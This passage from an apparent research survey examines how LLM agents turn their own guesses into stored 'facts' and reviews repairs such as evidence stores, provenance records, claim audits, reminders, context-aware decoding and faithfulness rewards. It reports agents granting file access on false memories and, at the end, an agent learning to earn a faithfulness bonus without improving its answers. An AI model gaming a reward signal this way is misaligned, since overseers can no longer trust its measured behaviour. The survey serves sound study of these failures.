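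In a second run, the model was instructed to play as if it had never seen the game. It avoided several errors of this kind but may also have lost some useful knowledge.

The report doesn't include the summaries or count how often such errors occurred. The summaries may have preserved the belief about the TEA, or the model may have recalled it from training each time. It is also unclear whether the agent had already learned in the game that the guard wanted a drink. The case shows that an agent's own goals and summaries can mislead it for hours, but it doesn't show that the agent overrode a fact it had retrieved.

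### Notes that lose updated facts

An agent that depends on its own notes may lose the correct fact. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested this with 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that change during a series of conversations. In one condition, the model saw all the relevant conversations. In the other, it read them one at a time, rewrote a note of at most 300 characters after each, and answered from the note alone.

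| Model | With the conversations | With its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly from the conversations but wrongly from its notes, and only one the other way round. Most errors happened because the notes had lost the relevant fact or still contained its old value. Forgetting a fact is different from confidently repeating a guess. For example, the model had read that someone called Rachel had moved to the suburbs, but when asked where she had moved, it answered that it had no information about her.

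To test whether 300 characters were too few for the notes, Patel ran GPT-4.1-mini on 25 of the questions with much longer histories. Accuracy fell from 68% with about two conversations to 28% with about 48. Raising the limit to about 7,150 characters changed every answer but left accuracy at 28%, because four answers became correct and four others became wrong. A test of 25 questions can't rule out a moderate benefit from longer notes, and a stronger model might make better use of the space.

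Commercial memory software also handles updates poorly. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a benchmark result in which two such products, Mem0 and Zep, scored 18% and 7% on simple questions about facts that had changed.

### How a remark becomes a stored fact

Memory software can also make a remark look more certain than it was. Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, use a language model to extract short "facts" from conversations, which is called consolidation. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave them a message that mentioned, between a complaint about a coffee machine and a goodbye, that Alice had "made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." The claim was false in Kwon's scenario, but agents that controlled access to files relied on the stored statement and gave Alice access she should not have had.

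Kwon tried five wordings of the remark, all casual, but all stating without any doubt that Alice was now an admin. Both products stored a flat statement each time. The tests therefore show that the software drops who said something and in what setting, more than they show that it drops hedges.

Kwon's tests of Zep, which stores facts as links in a graph, provide better evidence about hedges. Zep stored an unhedged statement for 11 of 12 people when the message began "rumor has it", but for none when it used "probably". Zep also kept the original messages next to the new statements.

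To find out how much the wording matters, Kwon put the false claim directly into the prompts of five models. The table shows how often the models wrongly granted access.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, according to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
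| The same, according to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Alice is an admin, but nobody has verified this | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure depends on the mix of requests, because models that accepted the claim granted every request an admin was cleared for and refused only those that required higher clearance.

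Naming the source made little difference. Most expressions of doubt made a large difference, but "reportedly" did not. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted access based on a claim marked "reportedly", it nearly always wrote in its explanation that the information was unverified. In the logic puzzles, models similarly adopted solutions they had rejected. GPT-5.4 did better on the access requests, wrongly granting only 5% when the claim was hearsay.

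In one of Kwon's tests, the prompt presented a wrong answer as the model's own conclusion and gave it no way to work out the right one. The five models repeated the wrong answer 50% to 100% of the time. When the prompt instead described the answer as an earlier note that nobody had checked, they repeated it 0% to 81% of the time.

In these tests, the agents had no evidence against the claim, so they weren't overriding a retrieved fact. When Kwon also gave three of the models an official directory that listed Alice's real clearance, they made no wrong decisions. A saved guess may therefore do most of its harm when the agent relies on it without checking the source again.

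Storing the original remark word for word made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less likely to grant access wrongly, but the other four models granted it as often as before. Telling the extracting model to preserve any doubt worked better, reducing wrong decisions about hedged remarks from 45% to 10%. But a hedge helps only if the agent that later reads it takes it into account.

### Lessons that agents largely ignore

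Agents don't rely equally on everything in their memory. Some systems save both full records of successful runs and short lessons that a model has drawn from earlier runs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested which kind agents use by changing the saved text and checking whether the agents did worse. For the full records, they removed the content, shuffled the steps or substituted records from unrelated tasks. For the lessons, they removed the content, garbled it, or replaced it with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols.

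Changing the full records usually lowered performance a lot, whereas changing the lessons usually made little difference. The same was true for larger models and for teams of agents. In a system that saved only lessons, agents on web tasks did worse without any lessons, but hardly any worse when the lessons were irrelevant or consisted of symbols. The presence of lessons seems to have helped more than their content did, though the study doesn't establish why.

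The result depends on the task. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the source of the question about Humphrey, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with its saved records and lessons intact, and 63% to 65% after any of the changes to them. Records of earlier runs apparently add little when a model can answer from what it already knows or from the pages it retrieves during the task.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents ignore saved lessons because many are too vague to guide a decision, models give more weight to the current task than to saved text, and some tasks don't require past experience. A measure of how much each part of the prompt affected the output supports the second reason. The lessons had little influence throughout the model's layers, and the current run had the most influence in the later layers.

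Lessons can still do harm. Agents completed some web tasks without lessons but failed the same tasks with them. In some of these failures, a lesson distracted the agent from the user's request. In others, the agent relied on an outdated assumption about the page, or decided too early that something had to be true and skipped a check. Distraction caused 62% to 79% of these failures for Qwen3-32B, depending on the type of site.

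Agents probably use a saved statement when they can apply it immediately, and ignore one that they first have to interpret. That would explain why these results seem to conflict with Kwon's, in which agents readily acted on what they had stored, and with *The Compliance Trap*, in which web-browsing agents followed wrong advice in most tasks. Kwon's memory about Alice settled the decision directly, and the wrong advice in *The Compliance Trap* named real buttons and links, while Zhao and colleagues' lessons were more general.

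If so, notes preserve mistakes better than they prevent them. An agent that reads the mistaken note "Humphrey's aunt is Eleanor de Bohun" can simply repeat it as its answer. An agent that reads "Check family relationships carefully" still has to find the relevant paragraphs and compare them. The Reflexion agent received feedback of that second kind between its attempts, and it named the mother as the aunt all five times. A note that quoted the sentence about Eleanor and her son might have helped more, but no one has tested this on agents that formed the wrong belief themselves.

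### Where the difference between observation and inference disappears

While a guess is still in the agent's reasoning, the agent can compare it with the retrieved page. Once a summary or a saved note replaces both, the agent has to reopen the source to check the guess. If a memory tool later returns the note, the agent also loses the label that separated its reasoning from outside text.

| Step | What researchers have measured | What is only plausible |
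|---|---|---|
| The agent reuses the guess | Models repeat wrong counts and false facts from what appears to be their own earlier output | How often this happens with an agent's own guesses in long searches |
| A summary absorbs it | Faithful summaries don't flag earlier errors | Summaries turn an agent's tentative guess into a flat statement |
| The agent or its software saves it | Memory software turns users' casual remarks and rumors into flat statements | The same software does this to an agent's own guesses |
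| The agent retrieves it | Models act on flat statements when they have no other evidence | They prefer a saved guess to a page that contradicts it |

The steps can't simply be combined into one overall rate, because a guess can also disappear between them. Patel's agents lost many correct facts from their notes, and guesses may be lost too. A memory can also keep facts and guesses apart from the start. *Eywa* (2026) describes one that stores source text unchanged and separately from the beliefs a model derives from it.

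## Keeping evidence apart from the agent's reasoning

A harness can store what an agent retrieves separately from what the agent writes, then use a new model call to answer from the retrieved text alone. Diehl and Lim built this kind of agent without retraining the model. It scored higher than an ordinary agent on all three of their question sets, and it needed about a seventh as many model calls as a method that checks every step.

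### Answering from a store the model cannot edit

The method is called Evidence-Inference Reconstruction (EIR). The agent starts with a question and a list of paragraph titles, and it can read up to six paragraphs. Meanwhile, the harness keeps three records:

- The evidence store holds every sentence the agent has read. Software copies each sentence and adds the paragraph's title, the sentence's position and the turn. The model can cite a sentence but can't add or change one.
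- The requirement list holds what the agent still needs to find, such as the name of someone's sister.
- The conclusion list holds what the agent currently believes, with the stored sentences it cites for each claim.

Each run then goes as follows:

1. One model call receives the question, the paragraph the agent has just read, both lists, the unread titles and the number of turns left. It proposes changes to the lists and either chooses another paragraph or submits an answer.
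2. Software checks that the changes refer to existing entries and that the citations refer to stored sentences. If any part fails, it discards the whole update. It doesn't check whether a sentence supports the claim.
3. If the model chose a paragraph, software adds its sentences to the store and the next turn begins.
4. When the model submits an answer or runs out of turns, the harness sets any submitted answer aside and makes a new call to the same model.

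The last call has only two inputs:

ŷ = f(q, E)

Here q is the question, E is the evidence store and ŷ is the final answer. A mistaken conclusion that Eleanor is the aunt could still lead the agent to read the wrong pages, but that conclusion would not be in the model's input when it answers.

### How much better the answers were

Diehl and Lim tested EIR with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Their baseline, Direct, is an ordinary agent that reasons, reads paragraphs and gives an answer. They also tested Agentic SSR and Reflexion, the two methods from the Humphrey example. Reflexion had outside help, because a controller that had access to the correct answer stopped it as soon as it answered correctly.

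The main score, Answer F1, measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so it can give partial credit for a wrong answer. For example, "Eleanor de Bohun" shares two of its three words with "Mary de Bohun", so it would score 67 out of 100. The last column of the table gives results for a single call that received every paragraph supplied with the question.

| Model and questions | Direct | Agentic SSR | Reflexion | EIR | All paragraphs, one call |
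|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 64.4 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 72.6 | 72.1 |
| Haiku 4.5, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.7 | 41.1 | 66.0 | 70.2 | 64.6 |
| Haiku 4.5, MuSiQue | 40.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, HotpotQA | 56.2 | 59.5 | 65.1 | 74.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.1 | 48.2 | 59.0 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, MuSiQue | 34.4 | 34.8 | 42.8 | 57.5 | 57.8 |
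| Average calls per question | 3.24 | 35.29 | 12.41 | 4.85 | 1 |

EIR scored 8.3 to 32.8 points higher than Direct, 10.6 to 29.1 higher than Agentic SSR and 1.1 to 15.9 higher than Reflexion. The 1.1-point difference, for Haiku on MuSiQue, could be due to chance, and Reflexion gave more answers there that exactly matched the reference. Each question cost about 0.74 cents with EIR, 2.7 cents with Agentic SSR, 1.1 to 1.3 cents with Reflexion and 0.31 cents with Direct.

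Part of Haiku's gain over Direct came from formatting. The scoring software failed to parse up to a fifth of Direct's responses. On the 800 MuSiQue questions where both methods gave parseable responses, the gain fell from 11.2 points to 3.8.

### What the improvement comes from

EIR's last call omits the earlier reasoning, but it also differs from Direct's answer in the evidence provided. As Diehl and Lim describe the prompts, Direct's contains the text returned by its previous action, whereas the prompt for EIR's last call contains every sentence the agent has read. Some of the gain may therefore come from having all the evidence at once. They report no test that gave the last call both all the evidence and the earlier reasoning, which would have separated the two effects. Experiments by Li and colleagues do suggest that the reasoning matters, since small models given the same evidence followed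 it far less often when they continued from a wrong reasoning trace.

The single call that included every paragraph averaged 65.6, close to EIR's 66.9, and cost less than a quarter as much. When a question comes with only ten or twenty paragraphs, an agent may not need to choose among them. But choosing raised the score by about six points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, perhaps because it left out distracting paragraphs.

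The lists contributed less than the final call. In one test, the model still updated the lists but didn't see them on later turns. Seeing the lists raised scores by 4.8 points for Haiku on MuSiQue and 2.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the other four differences could be due to chance. The agent also read less when it saw the lists. With Haiku on HotpotQA, it read 2.5 paragraphs per question instead of 5.0.

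Diehl and Lim also tried correcting the conclusions during the search. They linked each conclusion to the claims it depended on and used extra calls to revise it when one of those claims changed. Scores fell by 3 to 5 points on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and didn't clearly change on MuSiQue. At least for these questions, discarding the conclusions worked better than trying to keep them correct.

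### Searching five million paragraphs

A research agent normally has to find its own sources. In a further test, the agents answered the same HotpotQA questions by searching 5.23 million introductory paragraphs from Wikipedia.

| Method | GPT-4.1 Mini: Answer F1 | Calls | Haiku 4.5: Answer F1 | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 48.3 | 6.2 | 57.1 | 6.3 |
| Agentic SSR | 49.1 | 70.3 | 52.0 | 88.0 |
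| Reflexion | 57.0 | 27.9 | 62.2 | 32.6 |
| EIR | 61.7 | 7.6 | 61.4 | 12.0 |

EIR and Reflexion were about equally accurate with Haiku, but EIR used far fewer calls.

This test also gives the most direct evidence that the last call helps, because many EIR runs produced one answer during the search and another from the stored text. This happened in 909 of the 1,000 runs with GPT-4.1 Mini and 409 of the 1,000 with Haiku. In nearly all the others, the agent never submitted a valid answer during the search. In runs with both answers, the average score rose from 43.6 for the first answer to 64.8 for the second with GPT-4.1 Mini, and from 55.0 to 61.9 with Haiku. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the last call gained an exact match on 254 questions and lost one on 33. Some of these changes may reflect wording rather than better reasoning, since a shorter answer can match the reference more closely.

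### What a fresh answer cannot recover

EIR can't answer from a page the agent never read. In the main tests, 2,758 of its 6,000 answers didn't match the reference exactly, and in 1,248 of those cases the agent had missed at least one necessary paragraph. When Diehl and Lim supplied the missing paragraphs and repeated the last call, 26.8% of those answers became exact matches, compared with 1.4% when they repeated the call with the original evidence.

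In the other 1,510 cases, the agent had read everything it needed. Some of its answers were probably right but worded differently. Others must have been ordinary reasoning errors, which a new call can repeat.

An agent could also check for missing evidence before it finishes. When the model could request up to two more paragraphs for any question, the share of exact matches rose from 54.0% to 56.2%, and the number of calls rose by 37%. The extra reading corrected 211 answers but made 83 correct ones wrong.

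All of these questions have short factual answers. Discarding all of an agent's reasoning could do much more harm after hours of analysis, which the agent may not be able to repeat in one call.

### Keeping facts and hypotheses in separate notes

The agent can also keep its reasoning but separate its guesses from its facts. In *Track, Rank, Crack*, Liu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 maintain three lists while it searched: facts with their sources, hypotheses ranked by the evidence for them, and open questions. The table shows how often different versions answered 405 MuSiQue questions exactly right, where each question requires four linked facts.

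| What the agent maintained | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| No notes | 42.0% |
| Free-form notes | 41.7% |
| Facts with sources | 49.9% |
| Facts and hypotheses | 48.9% |
| Facts and open questions | 47.7% |
| All three lists | 53.1% |

A list of sourced facts helped, but free-form notes didn't. The versions with lists also included an instruction to copy facts exactly, and the harness prompted the agent to answer once it had used 70% of its turns. Without that prompt, the version with all three lists scored 49.1%, because the agent ran out of turns on a quarter of the questions.

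Unlike EIR, this method relies on the model to write the facts. The agent never retracts a fact during a run, so if it misreads a sentence, the mistake stays on the list of facts.

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes an agent that keeps extracted facts in a file outside its context. Each fact is linked to its source paper and marked as supporting, refuting or neutral. The agent reads and changes the file through short programs, so the harness doesn't paraphrase the file's contents as the run gets longer.

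### What the record of a stored fact needs

The sentences in EIR's store only have to last for one question. An agent that saves statements for later tasks needs to record where each one came from (its provenance). For this record, the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists the source type, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the supporting evidence, how the statement was derived, the confidence in it and its history of changes. The survey also recommends distinguishing between raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised memories.

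For the Humphrey question, an observation and an inference could have these records:

| Field | Observation | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The exact sentence identifying Mary as Eleanor's sister | Humphrey's aunt is Mary de Bohun |
| Type | Retrieved text | Inference |
| Written by | Software | The model |
| Evidence | Page and sentence number | Links to the sentences about Eleanor and Mary |
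| Derivation | Copied unchanged | Combined two family relationships |
| Time | When the agent opened the page | When the agent drew the conclusion |
| Status | Current | Review if either sentence changes |

The last field is necessary because a statement can be out of date even when the link to its source is accurate. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes a memory derived from a record that a later one replaced. The link still identifies the old record, so the agent also has to check whether a newer record exists.

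Software, rather than the model, should write the observations and set their type, because a model that can do so can also label its own guess as retrieved text. The model may add inferences as new entries that leave the observations unchanged. Corrections should also be new entries. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026), Mem0 overwrites old values and Memobase, a similar product, deletes the original messages after processing them, whereas Zep marks an old link as invalid but keeps it.

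In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system with this kind of separation. It stores exact excerpts from conversations, search cues such as names and dates, and factual claims. Every claim must link to at least one excerpt, and the cues can help the software find a claim but can't serve as facts. On BEAM-100K, a test with long conversations, the system scored 48.3, compared with 40.7 for the best alternative. On questions about contradictions it scored 32.3, compared with 20.6, but still handled most of them badly. On LoCoMo questions that combine several facts, it did slightly worse than some simpler systems.

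### Checking what goes into memory

A citation shows where a statement is supposed to come from, but the source may not support it. Zhu and Wu describe a "citation lock", which lets an agent cite only items it has opened, and argue that this rules out fabrication. Their software can enforce that rule, but a model can still misread a page it has opened.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, measured how well models catch unsupported memories. They examined 400 memories that language models had written from conversations. About a fifth made claims that the earlier conversation didn't support. Many of these errors combined true statements into a stronger one. For example, a model might record that a user moved to Boston for a new job when the user had only mentioned the move and the job separately.

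Three open-weight models then decided which memories to save and accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones. Qwen3-30B accepted 84.6% when it saw only the cited passages. It still accepted 76.9% when it saw more of the conversation and checked each part of the statement, a difference that could be due to chance. Rejecting every memory with weak citations wouldn't work either, because about 60% of the memories that seemed unsupported had support elsewhere in the conversation.

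In *When Not to Write Memory* (2026), human reviewers examined 133 candidate memories from agents' records and found none safe to save automatically. They rejected all 11 that had passed a verification check.

#### The SSGM proposal

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework called SSGM, which puts a layer of software between an agent and its memory. When the agent proposes a new memory ΔM, the software compares it with a protected set of core facts and rejects it if:

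ΔM ∧ M_core ⊨ ⊥

This means the new memory contradicts the core facts. When the agent reads from memory, the software filters out items that the user isn't allowed to see or that nobody has retrieved for a long time. It also keeps a permanent log of raw observations and periodically uses the log to correct the editable memory.

Lam and colleagues argue that these corrections limit the distortion that builds up when a model repeatedly rewrites its memories. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, T rewrites can add a total error of up to T × ε. Correcting the memory every N rewrites keeps the total near N × ε, plus any error that remains after the correction. With ε = 0.001, 500 rewrites could add 0.5, while correcting every 20 rewrites would keep the total near 0.02. But the argument assumes that the corrections work, and in practice a model might have to make them.

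The researchers present SSGM as a conceptual framework with hypotheses for future experiments, and did not test it. Its check would miss many guesses, because a statement can be unsupported without contradicting anything. For example, "Humphrey's aunt is Eleanor" would get into memory unless the core facts already identified Eleanor as his mother. The researchers acknowledge that a strict check can also reject true updates, such as a user's new address.

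### Auditing claims before the agent acts

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, check claims earlier, before an agent acts on them or saves them. Their method, SAVER, has four steps:

1. The model writes four lines of reasoning, each with different instructions, such as starting from the evidence or from assumptions.
2. Software selects two that differ in structure, so that they are less likely to share the same mistake.
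3. The model audits each step for six kinds of fault: missing assumptions, unmet preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralizations.
4. It rewrites only the faulty steps and audits the result again, for up to ten rounds.

In one example, the model estimated an arena's capacity as 3,700 from a range of 3,500 to 4,000. The audit flagged the estimate as unjustified, and the repaired version used the exact number from a source.

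The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. In the debate condition, several agents discussed the answer.

| Method | Exact answers | Steps with faults | Traces without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 38.3% | 27.4% | 24.9% |
| Debate | 43.1% | 23.9% | 36.7% |
| SAVER without the audit | 43.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| SAVER without the repairs | 44.0% | 37.6% | 33.7% |
| SAVER | 43.7% | 9.1% | 81.4% |

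The audit and repairs removed most of the faults but didn't make the answers more accurate. SAVER's gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning probably came from generating several candidates and choosing among them. The researchers also scored every method with the same kind of audit that SAVER uses to repair its reasoning, so the fault counts are less independent than they look.

Cleaner reasoning could still be useful if an agent saves its claims or acts on them, but the tests measured only answers and reasoning traces. All three models were small. Agentic SSR, which also checks reasoning before each action, likewise scored no better on average than Direct, though it made eleven times as many calls.

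### A second model that reminds the agent

An agent may also stop using a fact that is still in its context. Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta AI (2026) call this "behavioral state decay" in *Remember When It Matters*. They built a second agent that watches the first and decides when to remind it.

At every step, this memory agent reads the task, the last eight messages and its own notes. The notes include stable facts, such as requirements and tool results, and a record of what the first agent has tried. The memory agent updates the notes, then either writes a short reminder, which the harness adds to the first agent's next prompt, or writes nothing.

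In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but a tool result showed regular membership. The agent paid compensation based on the customer's claim when it had no reminders, but relied on the verified record when it had them. The false claim came from the customer rather than from the agent's own inference, but the reminders still led the agent to use a fact it had retrieved.

The table shows the share of tasks completed on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) and τ²-Bench (customer service). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the reminders.

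| Agent doing the task | Benchmark | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ²-Bench | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-Bench | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Sonnet's larger gains may come partly from the help of a stronger model. When Opus wrote reminders for itself, it completed two more tasks out of 85 on Terminal-Bench and seven more out of 278 on τ²-Bench, gains that could be due to chance.

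The effect of the reminders' timing is also unclear. In a separate comparison on τ²-Bench, Sonnet completed 61.2% of tasks with selective reminders and 61.5% with a reminder at every step. It completed 60.8% when the second model gave advice without keeping notes, and 58.6% when it saw all the notes at every step. Wu and colleagues favor selective reminders because they did best when the three service areas counted equally, but by less than a point.

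Reminders can also spread guesses. The researchers found that the memory agent sometimes stated speculative inferences too confidently. A reminder should therefore quote an observation and link to it, so that the agent reading the reminder can check the observation.

### Comparing the repairs

These repairs address different causes. The table doesn't rank them because researchers tested them on different tasks. It includes some repairs from earlier sections.

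| Repair | What it discards | Main cost | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer from stored sources (EIR) | All earlier reasoning | 1.6 more calls per question than Direct | The answer repeats an earlier wrong conclusion |
| New reasoning, with the old trace as notes | Nothing | About twice as much generated text | The answer repeats an earlier wrong conclusion |
| Removing the model's earlier replies | Its replies, and sometimes tool results | Possible loss of needed information | Later replies copy earlier mistakes |
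| Masking old observations | Older retrieved text | Agents may have to reopen pages | Irrelevant text makes evidence hard to use |
| Separate lists of facts and hypotheses | Nothing | More text on every turn | Guesses and facts look alike in notes |
| Provenance records | Nothing | Extra work when saving | A saved guess looks like a retrieved fact |
| Auditing claims (SAVER) | Faulty steps | Several drafts and repeated checks | Reasoning contains unsupported claims |
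| Reminders | Nothing | Another model call at every step | The agent stops using a fact it has seen |

EIR removes a wrong conclusion and keeps the source that contradicts it. Masking can remove that source and keep the wrong conclusion, because it drops old pages but not what the agent wrote about them. A harness that masks observations should also store the original text and use it for the final answer.

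### A sequence for a research agent

The following sequence combines the repairs. No study here has tested all of it together.

1. **Have software copy retrieved text into a store, with its source and position.** This is part of EIR, but no experiment has compared it with letting the model copy the text.
2. **List what is still missing and what the agent has concluded, with citations.** Experiments support this for some of the harder questions. On easier ones it mainly reduces reading.
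3. **Select the passages that bear on the question before answering.** Controlled tests support this, because distracting paragraphs made models follow the evidence less often. It is risky if the agent's own guess determines the selection.
4. **Answer in a new call that receives the question and those passages, without the earlier reasoning.** This has the strongest support, although mostly from small or older models and questions with short answers.
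5. **Compare the new answer with the one the agent proposed while searching, and reopen the sources if they differ.** This is untested. The new answer was usually the better one when only one of them was exactly right, but not always.
6. **If a necessary fact is missing, search again or report the gap.** More reading gave a small improvement in EIR and spoiled some correct answers. *Omni-Decision* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which an unresolved conflict between observations blocks the answer.
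7. **Save observations and inferences as separate entries, with links from each inference to its evidence.** Tests of conversational memory partly support this. Automatic checks of whether the evidence supports the inference are still unreliable.
8. **Before acting on a saved inference, reopen its source and look for a newer one.** In Kwon's access tests, models made no wrong decisions when they also had the official record. Researchers have not tested this step on inferences that an agent formed during its own research.

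## Decoding and training methods that make models follow evidence

A harness controls what a model reads, but the model may still give the evidence too little weight. Developers with access to the model itself can change how it chooses each word or reward it during training for using what it retrieves. Both approaches make small models follow documents more often, but they can also make a model follow false documents. Few of these methods deal with a wrong inference that the model has already written.

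### Context-aware decoding

Before a model writes a token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit, which the software converts into a probability. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for each token, with and without the document, and combines the two sets of logits:

adjusted logits = (1 + α) × logits with the document − α × logits without it

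With α at 0, nothing changes. Higher values favor the tokens that the document made more likely.

In the paper's example, LLaMA had a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 but still answered that Argentina had won two World Cups. Suppose "two" and "three" are the only possible answers, and the document raises the probability of "three", but "two" remains slightly more likely because of what the model learned in training.

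| | Log-odds of "three" over "two" | Probability of "three" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the document | −3.0 | 5% |
| With the document | −0.4 | 40% |
| Adjusted, α = 0.5 | 1.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 3.0 = +0.9 | 71% |
| Adjusted, α = 1 | 2 × (−0.4) + 1 × 3.0 = +2.2 | 90% |

The researchers tested this on passages in which a different name replaced the correct answer. With α at 1, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. For FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, the rate rose from 73.0% to 77.1%, but its accuracy on the unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

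### Why a written inference survives

In the example, the document shifts the log-odds by 2.6, from −3.0 to −0.4. The formula multiplies that shift by 1 + α and leaves everything else unchanged. If the enlarged shift is big enough, it outweighs the model's training knowledge.

The document is less likely to correct the answer when the model has already written a wrong inference. If the model has written that Argentina won two World Cups, that sentence is in the input to both runs, so the subtraction doesn't remove its effect. Suppose the sentence lowers both log-odds of "three" by 3, to −6.0 and −3.4. With α at 1, the result is −3.4 + 2.6 = −0.8, which gives "three" a probability of only 31%. The sentence may also make the document's shift smaller, since the models in Li and colleagues' continuation tests mostly repeated conclusions they had already written. A separate answer call can avoid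 both problems by leaving the inference out of the input.

*Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) applies the same formula to the model's own reasoning instead of a document. This is meant for models that ignore their reasoning and answer from the question alone, but it would strengthen a wrong inference as much as a correct one.

### When the document is wrong or unnecessary

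Context-aware decoding takes no account of whether a document is true. If the World Cup document were false, setting α to 1 would raise the probability of the false answer from 40% to 90%. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that several later methods share this weakness, because they all use some version of one formula:

log-odds = (1 − τ) × log-odds without the document + τ × log-odds with it

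Context-aware decoding sets τ to 1 + α. Values between 0 and 1 mix the two runs, while values above 1 give the document more influence than it has when the model simply reads it. Jiang and colleagues' method chooses τ at each token, partly by checking whether the model is more confident with the document or without it. On questions that the model could answer correctly without the document, but where the document was false, the method raised the rate of exact answers from below 6% to between 16% and 33%.

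Context-aware decoding can also cause errors when the retrieved document is true. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly answered Michael Gambon both without a passage and with one that named him, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. Their method avoids such errors by keeping the model's original choice when the model makes the same choice with and without the passage and is confident without it.

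The Dumbledore error occurs because the subtraction penalizes answers the model already knows, which are likely even without the passage. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested context-aware decoding on six open-weight models. It raised scores by 7.8 points on altered passages but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary ones, where it made 7.1% of the previously correct answers wrong.

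Lee and colleagues' own method compares the normal prompt with one that contains an unrelated passage and one that tells the model to ignore the passage. It raised scores by 7.2 points on altered passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. However, it made 3.7% of right answers wrong and took about three times as long to generate text. The researchers warn that it makes models follow false passages, so a system should check its sources first. *Accept or Repair* (2026) applies the correction only when the passage doesn't support the model's first answer. This protects many correct answers, but a false answer copied from a false passage would also pass the check.

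All these methods need the model's probabilities for possible next tokens. Tao and Agrawal couldn't use them with GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's interface doesn't expose the logits.

### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

Reinforcement learning for search agents often rewards a run only if its final answer is correct. An agent that correctly guesses "Mary de Bohun" and ignores the retrieved paragraphs gets the same reward as one that works out the answer from them. In *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "prior-driven reasoning" for cases where the agent forms an answer from training knowledge and searches mainly to confirm it. SeekBench likewise found that search-trained agents based fewer of their reasoning steps on evidence than the ordinary model did.

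Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured three kinds of faithfulness in an agent's run:

- *Think-search*: whether each query follows from the reasoning before it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged this, as did a smaller model that checks whether one text implies another.
- *Information-think*: whether the reasoning after a search result uses that result properly. Claude judged this as well.
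- *Think-answer*: whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning. For short answers, software checks whether the answer appears there.

On HotpotQA, Claude judged 82% of Search-R1's queries faithful to its reasoning, but only 56% of its reasoning faithful to the search results. The researchers therefore trained a new version with small bonuses for the second and third kinds:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × information-think + 0.02 × think-answer

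They left out think-search because agents already did well on it. A smaller model trained on Claude's judgments scored information-think during training, and it agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 cases. The table gives averages over seven question sets.

| Reward | Exact answers | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| With the information-think bonus | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
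| With both bonuses | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

Faithfulness improved much more than accuracy. The information-think gain may be overstated, because the researchers used the same small model to give the bonus and measure the result. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the source of the Humphrey question, the score rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%.

The timing of the bonuses also mattered. The agents in the table at first trained on correct answers alone, and the bonuses were phased in after one pass through the data. When the information-think bonus applied from the start, faithfulness reached 76.6% but accuracy was only 43.3%. An agent can therefore learn to earn the bonus without getting better at answering.

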